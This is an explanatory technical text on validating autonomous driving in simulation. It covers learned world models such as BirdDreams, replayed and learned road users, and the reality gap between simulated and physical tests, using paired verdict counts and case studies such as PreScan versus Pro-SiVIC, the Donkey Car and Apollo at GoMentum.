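A reconstruction is limited to places that somebody has driven through, while a world model can generate new scenes. The world model receives earlier images and an action, such as a change of steering angle, and predicts the images that follow. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes an early world model from the British company Wayve that works much like a language model. An encoder turns the video into tokens. A network then predicts the next tokens from the previous ones, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into video.

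*GAIA-1* reports that other road users react to the car and that the model can extrapolate beyond its training data, for instance to driving off the road. It supports both claims with examples, which show that the model can produce such scenes but not how often it gets them right.

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives a short overview of newer systems, which accept more kinds of input. Wayve's GAIA-2 responds to actions and scene descriptions. GAIA-4 supports closed-loop tests in recorded scenes, where some road users can react to the car while everything else follows the recording. The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate camera and lidar data. Its users can specify driving actions, a scene layout or a text description. This flexibility is a clear gain over hand-built models because an engineer can request a rare situation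 instead of modelling it. The overview includes no measurement of whether a driving system behaves the same way in these generated worlds as on the road.

BirdDreams, a system by Seo and colleagues, starts from a single camera image and generates two videos together. One shows the view from the car, and the other shows a simplified view from above, with vehicles as coloured boxes. In a camera image, one car can hide another, and the same shift in pixels can correspond to different speeds. In the view from above, a pixel always covers about 14 centimetres, which should make it easier for the network to learn how vehicles move.

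BirdDreams is a diffusion model. During training, a program mixes compressed video z with random noise ε,

x = (1 − σ)·z + σ·ε,

where σ lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps. It produces three compressed frames at a time, using the earlier ones as context. Errors in one piece therefore affect the next, so Seo and colleagues also trained the network on its own imperfect output.

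To make the car follow a given path, the program shifts and rotates the latest top view to match the car's movement. At 50 km/h, the surroundings move back by almost ten pixels in a tenth of a second. The network uses the shifted view as a guide and predicts how the other vehicles move.

Seo and colleagues measured realism in three ways. BirdDreams outperformed all the other models they tested on two standard scores for the similarity between generated and real video. For the third measure, they prescribed a human driver's path and used another network to reconstruct the car's path from the generated video. On NVIDIA's recordings, the reconstructed path deviated from the human path by 3.83 metres on average, compared with 5.88 metres for a similar model without the top view. Some of this deviation may be error in the reconstructing network. But in the braking test with detection at 17 metres,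 0.8 metres separated a stop from a collision, so a deviation of several metres would make the test result meaningless.

The path measurement covers only what human drivers did in the recordings. For other manoeuvres, Seo and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos and choose the one in which the surrounding vehicles behaved more realistically. In 375 comparisons, they chose BirdDreams 57% of the time and the model without the top view 24% of the time. For each video they rejected, they also marked its faults:

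| Fault | BirdDreams, share of all comparisons | Other model, share of all comparisons | BirdDreams, share of its rejected videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as vanishing vehicles | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% | 25% |
| No appropriate reaction to other traffic | 11% | 19% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other figures, because participants rejected BirdDreams in only 24% of comparisons. The table omits faults in the videos participants preferred, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the first column. The questions covered only vehicles, so the study does not show how realistically BirdDreams generates pedestrians. None of the three measurements involved a physical test or compared a driving system's response to generated images with its response to real ones.

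### Rare events and missing objects

Seo and colleagues trained BirdDreams on about 670 hours of driving. If an event occurs on average once in 1,000 hours, the probability that it never occurs in 670 hours is e^(−0.67), or 51%. The network will still generate a video when an engineer requests such an event, and it may look as convincing as any other. The recordings also contain few unusual actions, such as steering towards a kerb or braking too late.

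One remedy is to mix real recordings with simulations of unusual actions. Andreas Geiger, in one of KE:SAI's *Talks* from September 2026, reports that this helps world models follow commands that no competent driver would give. But the world model can inherit errors from the simulator that supplied the extra data.

Labels cause problems similar to those in a detector's training data. When a vehicle is temporarily hidden, Seo and colleagues interpolate between its last and next known positions to draw the top view for training. If a car stops for a second while hidden behind a lorry and then drives on, the interpolated track shows it moving steadily. A network trained on many such tracks may learn that hidden vehicles do not brake.

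World models can also wrongly add or remove parts of the scene. Outside the area visible in the first image, BirdDreams sometimes generates roads that differ from the map, so Seo and colleagues supplied the road layout for the human comparison. In the model without the top view, vehicles could disappear at complex junctions.

If a pedestrian fades out of a purely generated video before the car reaches her, no collision is recorded, and a failure can count as a pass. A conventional simulator detects collisions from the ground truth, but a purely generated video contains only the pedestrian's image. The top view in BirdDreams shows positions, but the same model generates it, and it extends only about 35 metres ahead of the car. AlpaSim reduces this problem by keeping the car's position separate from the renderer and using maps to calculate the score.

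### Replayed, rule-based and learned road users

A simulator with realistic images can still have unrealistic traffic. The simplest method, used in NAVSIM, replays recorded movements, so other road users cannot react to the vehicle being tested. The benchmark nuPlan also offers vehicles that keep their distance according to a fixed rule. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan's developers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because they are often uncooperative and hard to model.

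Gao and colleagues used replayed traffic in their AlpaSim tests. They trained their policy three times with different random seeds, and the three versions caused 44 frontal collisions in total. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. A real driver on the crossing road might have braked, so some of these collisions may be false alarms. Replay can also make a cautious policy look worse, since a car that stops correctly but moves off later than the human did may be hit from behind by a replayed vehicle.

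This limitation influenced the design of the policy. Gao and colleagues trained it to correct its steering but gave it no examples of when to slow down. They consider this separation suitable for tests with replayed traffic. Training in AlpaSim greatly reduced the number of scenes in which the car left its route or the road. Frontal collisions stayed at about 15 per 433 scenes, largely because an ordinary rule limited the car's speed behind a vehicle ahead. Without that rule, frontal collisions rose to 76.

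A learned road user is a network that receives the map and the recent movements of everyone nearby and predicts what one driver or pedestrian will do next. The simulator updates the positions accordingly and repeats the process. The network can learn hesitation or corner-cutting from recordings. NVIDIA plans to add a traffic model called CAT-K to AlpaSim. With a world model, traffic can come from a separate program, as in *DriveArena* (2024), or the model can generate it together with the images, as in BirdDreams.

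KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an averaging problem in driving policies. At a fork where some recorded drivers went left and others right, a network trained to minimise its average error steers between the lanes. A simulated driver trained this way can fail similarly. If half the recorded drivers brake hard for a car that cuts in and the others keep their speed, the average is gentle braking, which none of them did.

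A model that picks one of several possible reactions at random avoids the averaging problem. In one BirdDreams example, the same starting image and the same path for the tested car led to a collision with one random seed but not with another. An engineer could repeat the test with many seeds and count the collisions. But the count estimates real risk only if the model reproduces how often real drivers react in each way, which Seo and colleagues did not measure.

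Simulated road users can also learn without recordings. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes agents that learned by driving among each other on maps from CARLA. The software simulates 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight graphics processors, so the agents encounter many more dangerous situations than any recording contains. They perform almost as well as the best planners on common benchmarks. However, a test also needs road users who make human mistakes, and this training does not ensure that the agents make them.

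### Errors shared by the simulator and the policy

The worst case for a tester is a simulator that is wrong in the same situations as the driving policy. Suppose a policy would fail in 2% of real situations, and the simulator misrepresents 5% of situations in a way that hides any failure. If the errors are independent, simulated tests still reveal failures in 1.9% of situations. But if both come from the same gap in the recordings, the 2% may lie entirely within the 5%, and the tests would reveal none of the failures.

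Shared data sources make this overlap plausible. KE:SAI trained its November 2026 policy on 1,800 hours of data, about 1,650 of which come from the NVIDIA data set that also supplies scenes for AlpaSim. Another seven hours come from AlpaSim's reconstructed training scenes. AlpaGym, another NVIDIA program, trains policies inside AlpaSim by rewarding good driving, so a team can train and test in the same simulator. As with SMIRK's pedestrian figures, testing on different scenes does not remove peculiarities that the reconstruction method introduces into every scene.

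The simulator and the policy can even contain the same network. Seo and colleagues extended BirdDreams to predict the car's own path, with an average error of 0.295 metres over three seconds for the best of six predictions. If one copy of such a network drove in a world that another copy generated, pedestrians that the network tends to overlook might also be missing from the images.

Results from AlpaSim show how much training in the test simulator can affect a planner's score. Four planners that had never trained there scored zero in 217 to 349 of the 433 scenes. Two policies that had trained there (Gao and colleagues' Lao Siji and a version of KE:SAI's py123d_garage) scored zero in about 35 and 63 scenes, respectively. Better driving may explain part of the difference, but Gao and colleagues point out that the other planners' results reflect their unfamiliarity with the simulator as much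 as their driving ability.

### Rankings across benchmarks

The same models should rank highest in every learned simulator that measures driving ability reliably. The KE:SAI release of November 2026 includes a program that tests a policy on six benchmarks. KE:SAI's own policy, with the same weights on all six, performs about as well on each as the best published policy trained only by imitating human drivers. That best published policy may differ between benchmarks, so the comparison does not show whether a fixed group of models keeps its ranking.

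Gao and colleagues ran such a group on four benchmarks. HUGSIM and Odyssey, like AlpaSim, are closed-loop simulators that render reconstructed scenes, while NAVSIM is an open-loop test. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ:

| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.5 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| openpilot, before retraining | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 82.0 |
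| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 93.7 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.5 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | – |

The ranking changes considerably between benchmarks. DrivoR leads on NAVSIM but is fourth on AlpaSim and Odyssey and fifth on HUGSIM. UniAD comes last on AlpaSim and Odyssey but is level with DrivoR on HUGSIM. Lao Siji scores far above WA-JEPA on AlpaSim, where only Lao Siji had trained, but the two are level on HUGSIM, where neither had trained. This suggests that much of Lao Siji's lead is specific to AlpaSim, though the scoring rules also differ.

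The rankings show some stability, since Lao Siji, py123d_garage and WA-JEPA take the top three places on both HUGSIM and Odyssey. However, the recordings that Gao and colleagues used for training overlap with 68 of the 100 Odyssey routes. They found no clear advantage on those routes, but the uncertainty was too large to exclude one. They also declined to calculate a rank correlation from so few models. All three closed-loop simulators rely on reconstruction, so they may share the same faults.

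### Pairing AlpaSim with real drives

NVIDIA has compared AlpaSim with real driving in its Sim2Val project. Appearance plays no part in the method, which tests whether simulated results help to predict real ones. As *Sim2Val* (2025) explains, engineers pair each real drive with a simulated counterpart and use the correlation between the two to estimate a real-world quantity more precisely. Let ȳ be the average result of the real drives, x̄ the average of their simulated counterparts and X̄ the average of a much larger set of simulated drives. The estimate is

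ȳ − β·(x̄ − X̄),

where β is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulated drives in the pairs were easier than average, the formula corrects the real result accordingly. With a very large simulated set, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

NVIDIA reports that AlpaSim reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%. Under the formula's ideal conditions, a reduction of 83% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91, and engineers would need only about a sixth as many real drives for the same precision.

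Simulated results can correlate highly with real ones and still differ from them. Suppose AlpaSim always let the detector find the pedestrian 10 metres too early. The correlation would be perfect, and the formula would give the correct average detection distance because the real drives in the pairs correct the constant error. But a braking test run only in AlpaSim would still pass cars that hit the pedestrian on the road. The method therefore reduces the number of physical tests without replacing them.

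## Comparing simulated tests with physical tests

NVIDIA uses its pairs of real and simulated drives to correct an average. An engineer who wants to rely on a single simulated pass needs to know whether the real car would have passed the same test. The most direct way to find out is to run the same scenario in simulation and with the real car, using the same driving software and pass criterion, and compare the results.

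Lambertenghi and colleagues define the reality gap as the difference between anything obtained from a simulation, such as an image or a manoeuvre, and its real counterpart. The definition covers both a slightly wrong pixel and a missed collision, so describing the gap means little without specifying the quantity compared.

### Four levels of the reality gap

Engineers can compare a simulated braking test with a real one at four levels:

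| Level | Quantity compared | Example from the braking test at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | Pixels, lidar points, radar echoes | The simulated image contains less noise |
| Component output | Detections, steering angles | The detector finds the pedestrian at 25 metres in simulation and at 15 metres in reality |
| Vehicle behaviour | Path, speed, distances | The simulated car stops 8.8 metres before her, and the real car reaches her at 16 km/h |
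| Test verdict | Pass or fail | A simulated pass and a real failure |

A simulated test and a physical test can agree at one level and differ at the next. Nearly identical images can lead to different detections. Two cars that receive the same steering commands can follow different paths if their tyres differ or one responds later. Close to the pass limit, a difference of a few centimetres can change the test result.

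A simulated test and its physical counterpart can reach the same verdict even if they differ at the lower levels, because errors can cancel. Suppose the camera model lets the detector find a pedestrian at 20 metres instead of the real 15, and the vehicle model brakes at 5 m/s² instead of the real 8. At 50 km/h, the simulated car needs 23.5 metres to stop and the real car needs 16.2, so both cars hit the pedestrian. If the engineers then correct only the brake model, the simulated car stops with 3.8 metres to spare while the real car still hits her, so a more accurate simulator now gives the wrong verdict. A team that improves one model therefore has to repeat its paired tests.

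### Counting verdicts in pairs

When simulated and real verdicts differ, the simulation has produced either false confidence (a simulated pass and a real failure) or a false alarm (a simulated failure and a real pass). Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios once in a simulator and once on a test track:

| | Real failure | Real pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Simulated pass | 5 | 75 | 80 |
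| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Half of the simulated failures are false alarms, and five of the 80 simulated passes fail in the physical test. These five make up a third of all real failures. The overall failure rates, 20% in simulation and 15% in physical tests, don't reveal these errors because they are close and make the simulator seem slightly cautious.

This could not have been inferred from the totals alone, because with 20 simulated and 15 real failures, anywhere from 0 to 15 scenarios could fail in both settings. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about three scenarios would fail in both by chance.

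The share of matching verdicts is also a poor guide. It is 85% here, but a program that returned a pass for every scenario would also match 85% of the real verdicts while missing every real failure. Adding 900 easy scenarios that pass in both settings would raise the share to 98.5% and reduce false confidence to 0.5% of the simulated passes. The simulator would still miss a third of the real failures, and half of the simulated failures would still be false alarms.

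False confidence is the more serious of the two errors, because it can let a dangerous fault reach the road. A team can reduce it by requiring a larger margin in simulation, but this can cause more false alarms. If four of the five missed failures had passed in simulation with less than a metre to spare, a one-metre margin would catch them, but it would also turn every correct pass that close into a false alarm. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report both error rates and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit. Some disagreements between simulated and physical tests will be due to chance, since a flaky test can give different results when it is repeated.

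### One warning system in two simulators

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than a physical test and can show that at least one of them is wrong. Two years before SMIRK, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, using PeVi, a driver assistance system that warns of pedestrians but does not brake. They moved PeVi unchanged from the simulator PreScan to ESI Pro-SiVIC.

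Borg and colleagues kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find dangerous encounters. The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. They counted a safety violation when the car and the pedestrian came within one metre or half a second of a collision and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian.

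The search found 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, which suggests close agreement. But the two searches had found different scenarios. When the team ran each set in the other simulator, many violations disappeared:

| Scenarios found in | Run again in | Violations that recurred | Violations that disappeared | New violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 | 151 | 38 |
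| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 | 24 | 0 |

In 106 of the 151 cases, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough to count as a dangerous encounter. In the other 45 they did, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The simulators therefore differed both in how they moved the road users and in the input they gave the warning system.

The results also pointed to different faults. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car drove faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only pattern the simulators shared was that all scenarios above 72 km/h led to violations. An engineer with only one simulator might have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

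PreScan and Pro-SiVIC showed the scenes differently. The pedestrian in PreScan was a man who swung his arms, and the one in Pro-SiVIC was a woman in different clothes who ran like a sprinter. Mountains hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC. The simulators also passed data to PeVi differently. About a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages were lost, so the team ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

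Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators and choosing pass criteria that depend less on a simulator's internals. When they ran Pro-SiVIC's scenarios in PreScan, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning area changed by at most a metre in 87% of cases, but the smallest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of all cases. PeVi reports a fixed value of four seconds if the sensor finds no pedestrian, so a single missed detection can cause a change this large.

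Their experiment included no physical test, so it cannot show which simulator was closer to reality. The percentages also apply only to scenarios that a search had selected for danger. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a more detailed one on a broader set of scenarios. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios with the driving system Autoware and in 62.3% with the driving system FrenetiX. But nearly all the agreement came from shared passes, because both simulators reported a failure in the same scenario in only 1.7% of all cases. When one simulator reported a failure, the other also reported one in fewer than one case in ten.

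*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses three simulators and counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three. This reduces false alarms but can increase false confidence. Even with only two simulators, the rule would discard 151 of the 229 violations that Borg and colleagues found in PreScan, and some of those might occur on a real road.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives some evidence that combining simulators helps predict failures. The paper tested a lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized the failures on which both agreed. Together, the simulators predicted the network's failures on a digital twin better than either did alone. But the digital twin is also a simulation, so the result does not show that the pair would predict failures of a physical car.

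### Matching steering angles, different paths

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, did use a physical car, the Donkey Car, an open-source model at a scale of 1:16. It drove at up to 1.4 m/s around an 11-metre indoor track, and a simulated copy of the car drove around a simulated copy of the track. Three networks computed the steering angle from the camera image: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, which Ul Haq and colleagues had also tested.

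In normal laps, the distributions of steering angles did not differ statistically significantly between simulation and reality. The car's position in the lane differed significantly for all three networks, although for Epoch the difference was negligible in size. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the mechanical response may be the causes. They point out that comparing only the steering angles would have led them to conclude wrongly that the simulation matched reality.

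The physical car could not measure its own position in the lane, so another network estimated it from the camera images. This network was trained on simulated images that an image generator had made to look real. On real images with known positions, its estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average, about 4% of the track's width. Measurements from a physical test can therefore depend on simulation too.

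They then disturbed the camera images in both settings, for instance with noise, blur, artificial fog or changed brightness. Each network drove one lap in each setting with each of 19 disturbances at five strengths, which gave 285 pairs of laps. A lap counted as failed if the car left the track, even if it returned. The car failed 69% of the simulated laps and 72% of the physical ones. As in the invented example, the rates were similar although many pairs of laps had different results. Stocco and colleagues followed up 86 simulated passes, and in 25 cases (29%) the car failed the matching physical lap. Their totals imply that about one in ten simulated failures was a false alarm, meaning that the car passed the physical lap.

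The size and direction of the error depended on the disturbance:

| Disturbance | Simulated passes | Physical passes | Laps in each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation | 18 | 7 | 45 |
| Blur | 21 | 13 | 75 |
| Reduced image resolution | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Adversarial patterns | 4 | 14 | 36 |

An attacker computes an adversarial pattern, a slight change to the image, to make the network steer the wrong way. Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 laps with these patterns in simulation and none on the physical track, probably because the noise in real images weakened the patterns. Stocco and colleagues conclude that simulation alone is enough for testing these attacks, since none had a worse effect on the physical car than in simulation. This conclusion holds for a team that wants to avoid missing failures, but the team would have to accept many false alarms.

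For the other disturbances, they tried to identify which simulated passes to distrust. They repeated each prediction with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off and used the scatter of the results as a measure of the network's uncertainty. Of the 25 simulated passes that failed the physical test, 21 were among the 42 with above-median uncertainty. Skipping the physical test for the other 44 would have saved about half the effort but missed four failures. The method needs to be checked on new data, because the median came from the same runs.

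The 29% figure cannot be applied to full-size cars. A model car handles differently because of its weight, tyres and motor, and the track had no other road users. The team also trained each network separately for the two settings, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in training. The networks are small and old, and the training data came from only 30 laps per setting. A current network trained on varied lighting would probably cope better with changed brightness. But matching steering angles can lead to different paths in a car of any size, because each small deviation changes the next image in a closed loop.

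*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the levels more strictly. It compares vehicle-in-the-loop tests with real driving and with mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to a real car's sensor data. Of its 311 test runs, 126 cover driving behaviour, 95 cover the car's response to commands and 90 cover perception. For perception, it compares camera images and lidar point clouds from matching positions. If a car follows a different path in one setting, engineers can check whether it responds differently to the same command or receives different sensor data there.

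### Repeating simulated scenarios on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran a paired test with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from camera and lidar recordings. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts, how far she walks before hesitating and how long she hesitates.

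The team simulated 1,294 combinations. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, and 2% of the runs were. From these results, they chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones (F), three safe ones with unsafe cases nearby (M), and two safe ones surrounded by other safe cases (S). A dummy on a motor-driven platform replaced the pedestrian:

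| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs that the simulation predicted to be unsafe, five were unsafe in the physical tests, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 were safe. Simulation was useful for finding failures, since seven cases picked at random from a set in which 2% were unsafe would probably have included no unsafe ones.

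Three of the eight predicted failures were false alarms if each run is counted separately, but F1 and F2 both produced unsafe runs on the track, so neither case was a false alarm as a whole. An engineer who drove F1 only once might have seen a distance of 6.19 metres and dismissed a failure that led to a collision in another run.

The simulated distance was a poor guide to the danger on the track. M3 had a larger simulated distance than S1, yet one of its track runs was a near miss. Fremont and colleagues had classed M3 as marginal because similar cases were unsafe in simulation. That classification was a better warning than the distance, though this is only one case. The two S cases had no unsafe runs, but five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

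To narrow down the causes of the gap, the team took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. This removed errors in triggering the dummy, which an operator had started by hand after a countdown. The largest deviation between the simulated and real car was still 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Other possible causes include errors in the starting position, a less dense simulated lidar signal and different computers running Apollo. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

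The six unsafe track runs had several causes. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner alternated between yielding and driving on. The same test case can therefore fail for different reasons in simulation and on the track, so fixing the simulated failure may not fix the real one.

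Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, so the small number of pairs is understandable. The software was a version from January 2019, the latest that worked on their hardware, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often current driving systems make mistakes. The comparison also covers only one manoeuvre at one junction. The variation between physical runs is still a problem with current software, because a single run in each setting can make a good simulator look inaccurate or a poor one look accurate.

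### Camera detection by day and in bad weather

Simulated and physical tests of camera detectors can use recorded video, which removes differences caused by steering and braking. In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) set up a scenario on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran an object detector from series production on all the videos, calculated the same performance scores for the real and simulated ones, and used the difference to measure the gap between simulation and reality. In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space*, Reway, Drechsler and Wachtel made a similar comparison for a network that marks obstacle-free space.

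Such open-loop tests measure the gap only at the level of component output, and even there equal scores can hide different errors.

In later work, Reway tested cameras and radars in scenarios based partly on those of the consumer test programme Euro NCAP. He repeated proving-ground drives in a laboratory and fed the simulation to the sensors in two ways. In over-the-air stimulation, the real sensor receives light or radio waves, for instance from a screen in front of the camera. In direct data injection, the simulator bypasses the front of the sensor and supplies the data electronically. The gap between simulated and physical tests was consistently smaller with over-the-air stimulation, which includes the real lens and image sensor.

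Detection results were mostly worse in simulation than in reality. Reway concludes that daytime tests can move to simulation, but that tests in bad weather still require real drives until better weather models exist. A simulator that underestimates performance tends to produce false alarms, which are less dangerous than false confidence. But even if it does so on average, it can still overestimate performance in individual scenarios.

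Other experiments found the opposite bias, with simulation easier than reality. Hemion and colleagues suspected that synthetic night images are too clear, and the simulated Donkey Car performed better under changed brightness than the physical one. Simulation is not consistently harder or easier than reality, so each team has to measure the direction of the error for its own detector, simulator and conditions. The gap that Reway and colleagues measured in 2020 may therefore be different for a current detector.

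*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated rendered car-interior scenes in a real vehicle and compared a model's descriptions of 53 pairs of rendered and real images. It ran the model three times on each image and used the majority answer to reduce random variation. The results agreed for 89% of the features compared, and the paper describes simulation as a reliable substitute in early validation. The 89% includes features that the model got wrong in both images as well as those it got right in both, so it does not show how often the model was right on the rendered image but wrong on the real one. Results for car interiors also may not apply to streets.

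### From a discrepancy to a wrong verdict

In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a survey of 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests, selected from 4,195 publications. Of these studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and 56 only measure it. Fifteen of the studies that propose a way to reduce the gap contain no substantive evaluation of whether it works. The measures used are concentrated at the lower levels:

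| Group of measures | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only eight studies report how often tests passed or failed or how often a driver had to take over. The 61 studies with measures from more than one group come closer to connecting the levels, but only nine of them cover at least three groups and only three cover all four. Even these may not show that a difference in the images changed the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies trace this causal chain, so their survey does not demonstrate the link, though individual studies may. The survey also excludes industrial reports and other work without verifiable peer review, and carmakers may have unpublished paired tests.

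To find the cause of a wrong verdict, engineers have to intervene in the simulation. In the braking test at dusk, the simulated car passed and the real one hit the pedestrian. The team can rerun the simulation and change only the detection distance, setting it to the 15 metres measured in the real test. If the simulated car now hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h, the late detection explains the real failure. If it still stops, something else is the cause, such as the brakes. The second simulation by Fremont and colleagues similarly ruled out the dummy's timing as the only cause of the different paths.

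Changing one quantity at a time is not always enough. In the earlier example with two cancelling errors, correcting the brakes alone produces a false pass, while correcting both the brakes and the detection distance gives the right result because neither error remains. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary several discrepancies separately and together. They also suggest judging a simulator by whether it leads to the same engineering decision as physical tests, such as which of two software versions to choose.

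These interventions are easiest in a system built from separate modules, where engineers can replace the detector's output without changing the planner. A network that turns images directly into steering commands has no list of detected objects to replace. Engineers can still alter the simulated images, for example by adding the noise of a real camera at dusk, and see whether the car begins to fail. They must also make a comparable change in a physical test, because the Donkey Car experiments showed that the same disturbance can affect a simulated and a physical car differently.

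## From a set of simulated tests to a claim about risk

Suppose a team runs 10,000 simulated scenarios and its driving function fails in 20 of them. Even if every pass or fail verdict is right, this count alone does not show how often the function will fail on the road. If the scenarios are a random sample of ordinary traffic, the function fails in one of every 500 encounters, which would be alarming. If engineers chose them because they are dangerous, 20 failures may be a good result.

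### Where scenarios come from

Experts can write scenarios before a prototype exists. They go through the ODD and ask, for instance, what could hide a pedestrian from the camera. The resulting scenarios cover only hazards that somebody has thought of.

Recorded traffic adds situations that nobody thought of. It also shows how often each one occurs, provided that the recording cars drove a representative mix of routes and times, but most of it is uneventful. Crash reports contain only events that ended badly, but engineers usually have to guess some of the speeds and positions when they turn a report into a simulation. The reports also reflect human failures, such as falling asleep at the wheel, which a computer does not do. A computer may instead make errors that hardly any human driver would, such as driving into a coned-off lane.

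Engineers reconstruct some scenarios from driving logs or crash reports, two sources that Lambertenghi and colleagues list. These scenarios need a model of how the other road users react as soon as the tested car departs from the original events.

### What coverage of an ODD can mean

The standard ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) sets out how to evaluate scenarios for an ADS and turn them into test cases. The evaluation criteria include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, as well as coverage of the requirements and the operational domain. A test case adds to the scenario an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result.

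Engineers use the word "coverage" in several senses:

| Object of coverage | Full coverage means | Faults that can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Each condition in the ODD occurs in at least one test | The detector misses children at night, but the tests show children only by day |
| Pairs of conditions | Every two conditions occur together in at least one test | The detector misses children at night in rain |
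| Ranges of quantities | The tests fill each range at a chosen spacing | The car fails only at a speed between two tested values |
| Traffic | The tests represent a stated share of real encounters | The car fails in the remaining encounters |

These goals require very different numbers of simulation runs. Ul Haq and colleagues needed only 90 scenarios to cover every pair of values of 32 attributes, while a grid of six quantities with ten values each has a million combinations. At 5.6 minutes per run, the average Amini and colleagues measured for Pylot, one computer would need almost 11 years to run them all.

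To cover a share of traffic, a team has to know how much traffic is missing from its catalogue. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics gives a rough answer. If engineers sort 10,000 randomly recorded encounters into types and 50 types occur exactly once, the probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. A fleet with a million encounters a day would then have about 5,000 of unseen types, most of them presumably harmless. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters, and it no longer applies once the fleet moves to another city or starts to use motorways.

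### Searching for failures

A program can search for the dangerous combinations instead of filling a grid. Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* for a motion planner on a straight two-lane highway, where the car starts behind a slower vehicle and has to follow or overtake it.

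The program first simulates a few scenarios spread over the ranges. As a rule of thumb, it needs two to five scenarios per quantity varied. It gives each run a criticality score, based for instance on the time to collision. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested scenario and the uncertainty of that prediction. From this model it draws a random function consistent with the results so far, and simulates the scenario where this function is highest. This scenario is sometimes in a region already found to be dangerous and sometimes in one where few scenarios have been tested. The program adds the new result and repeats the process.

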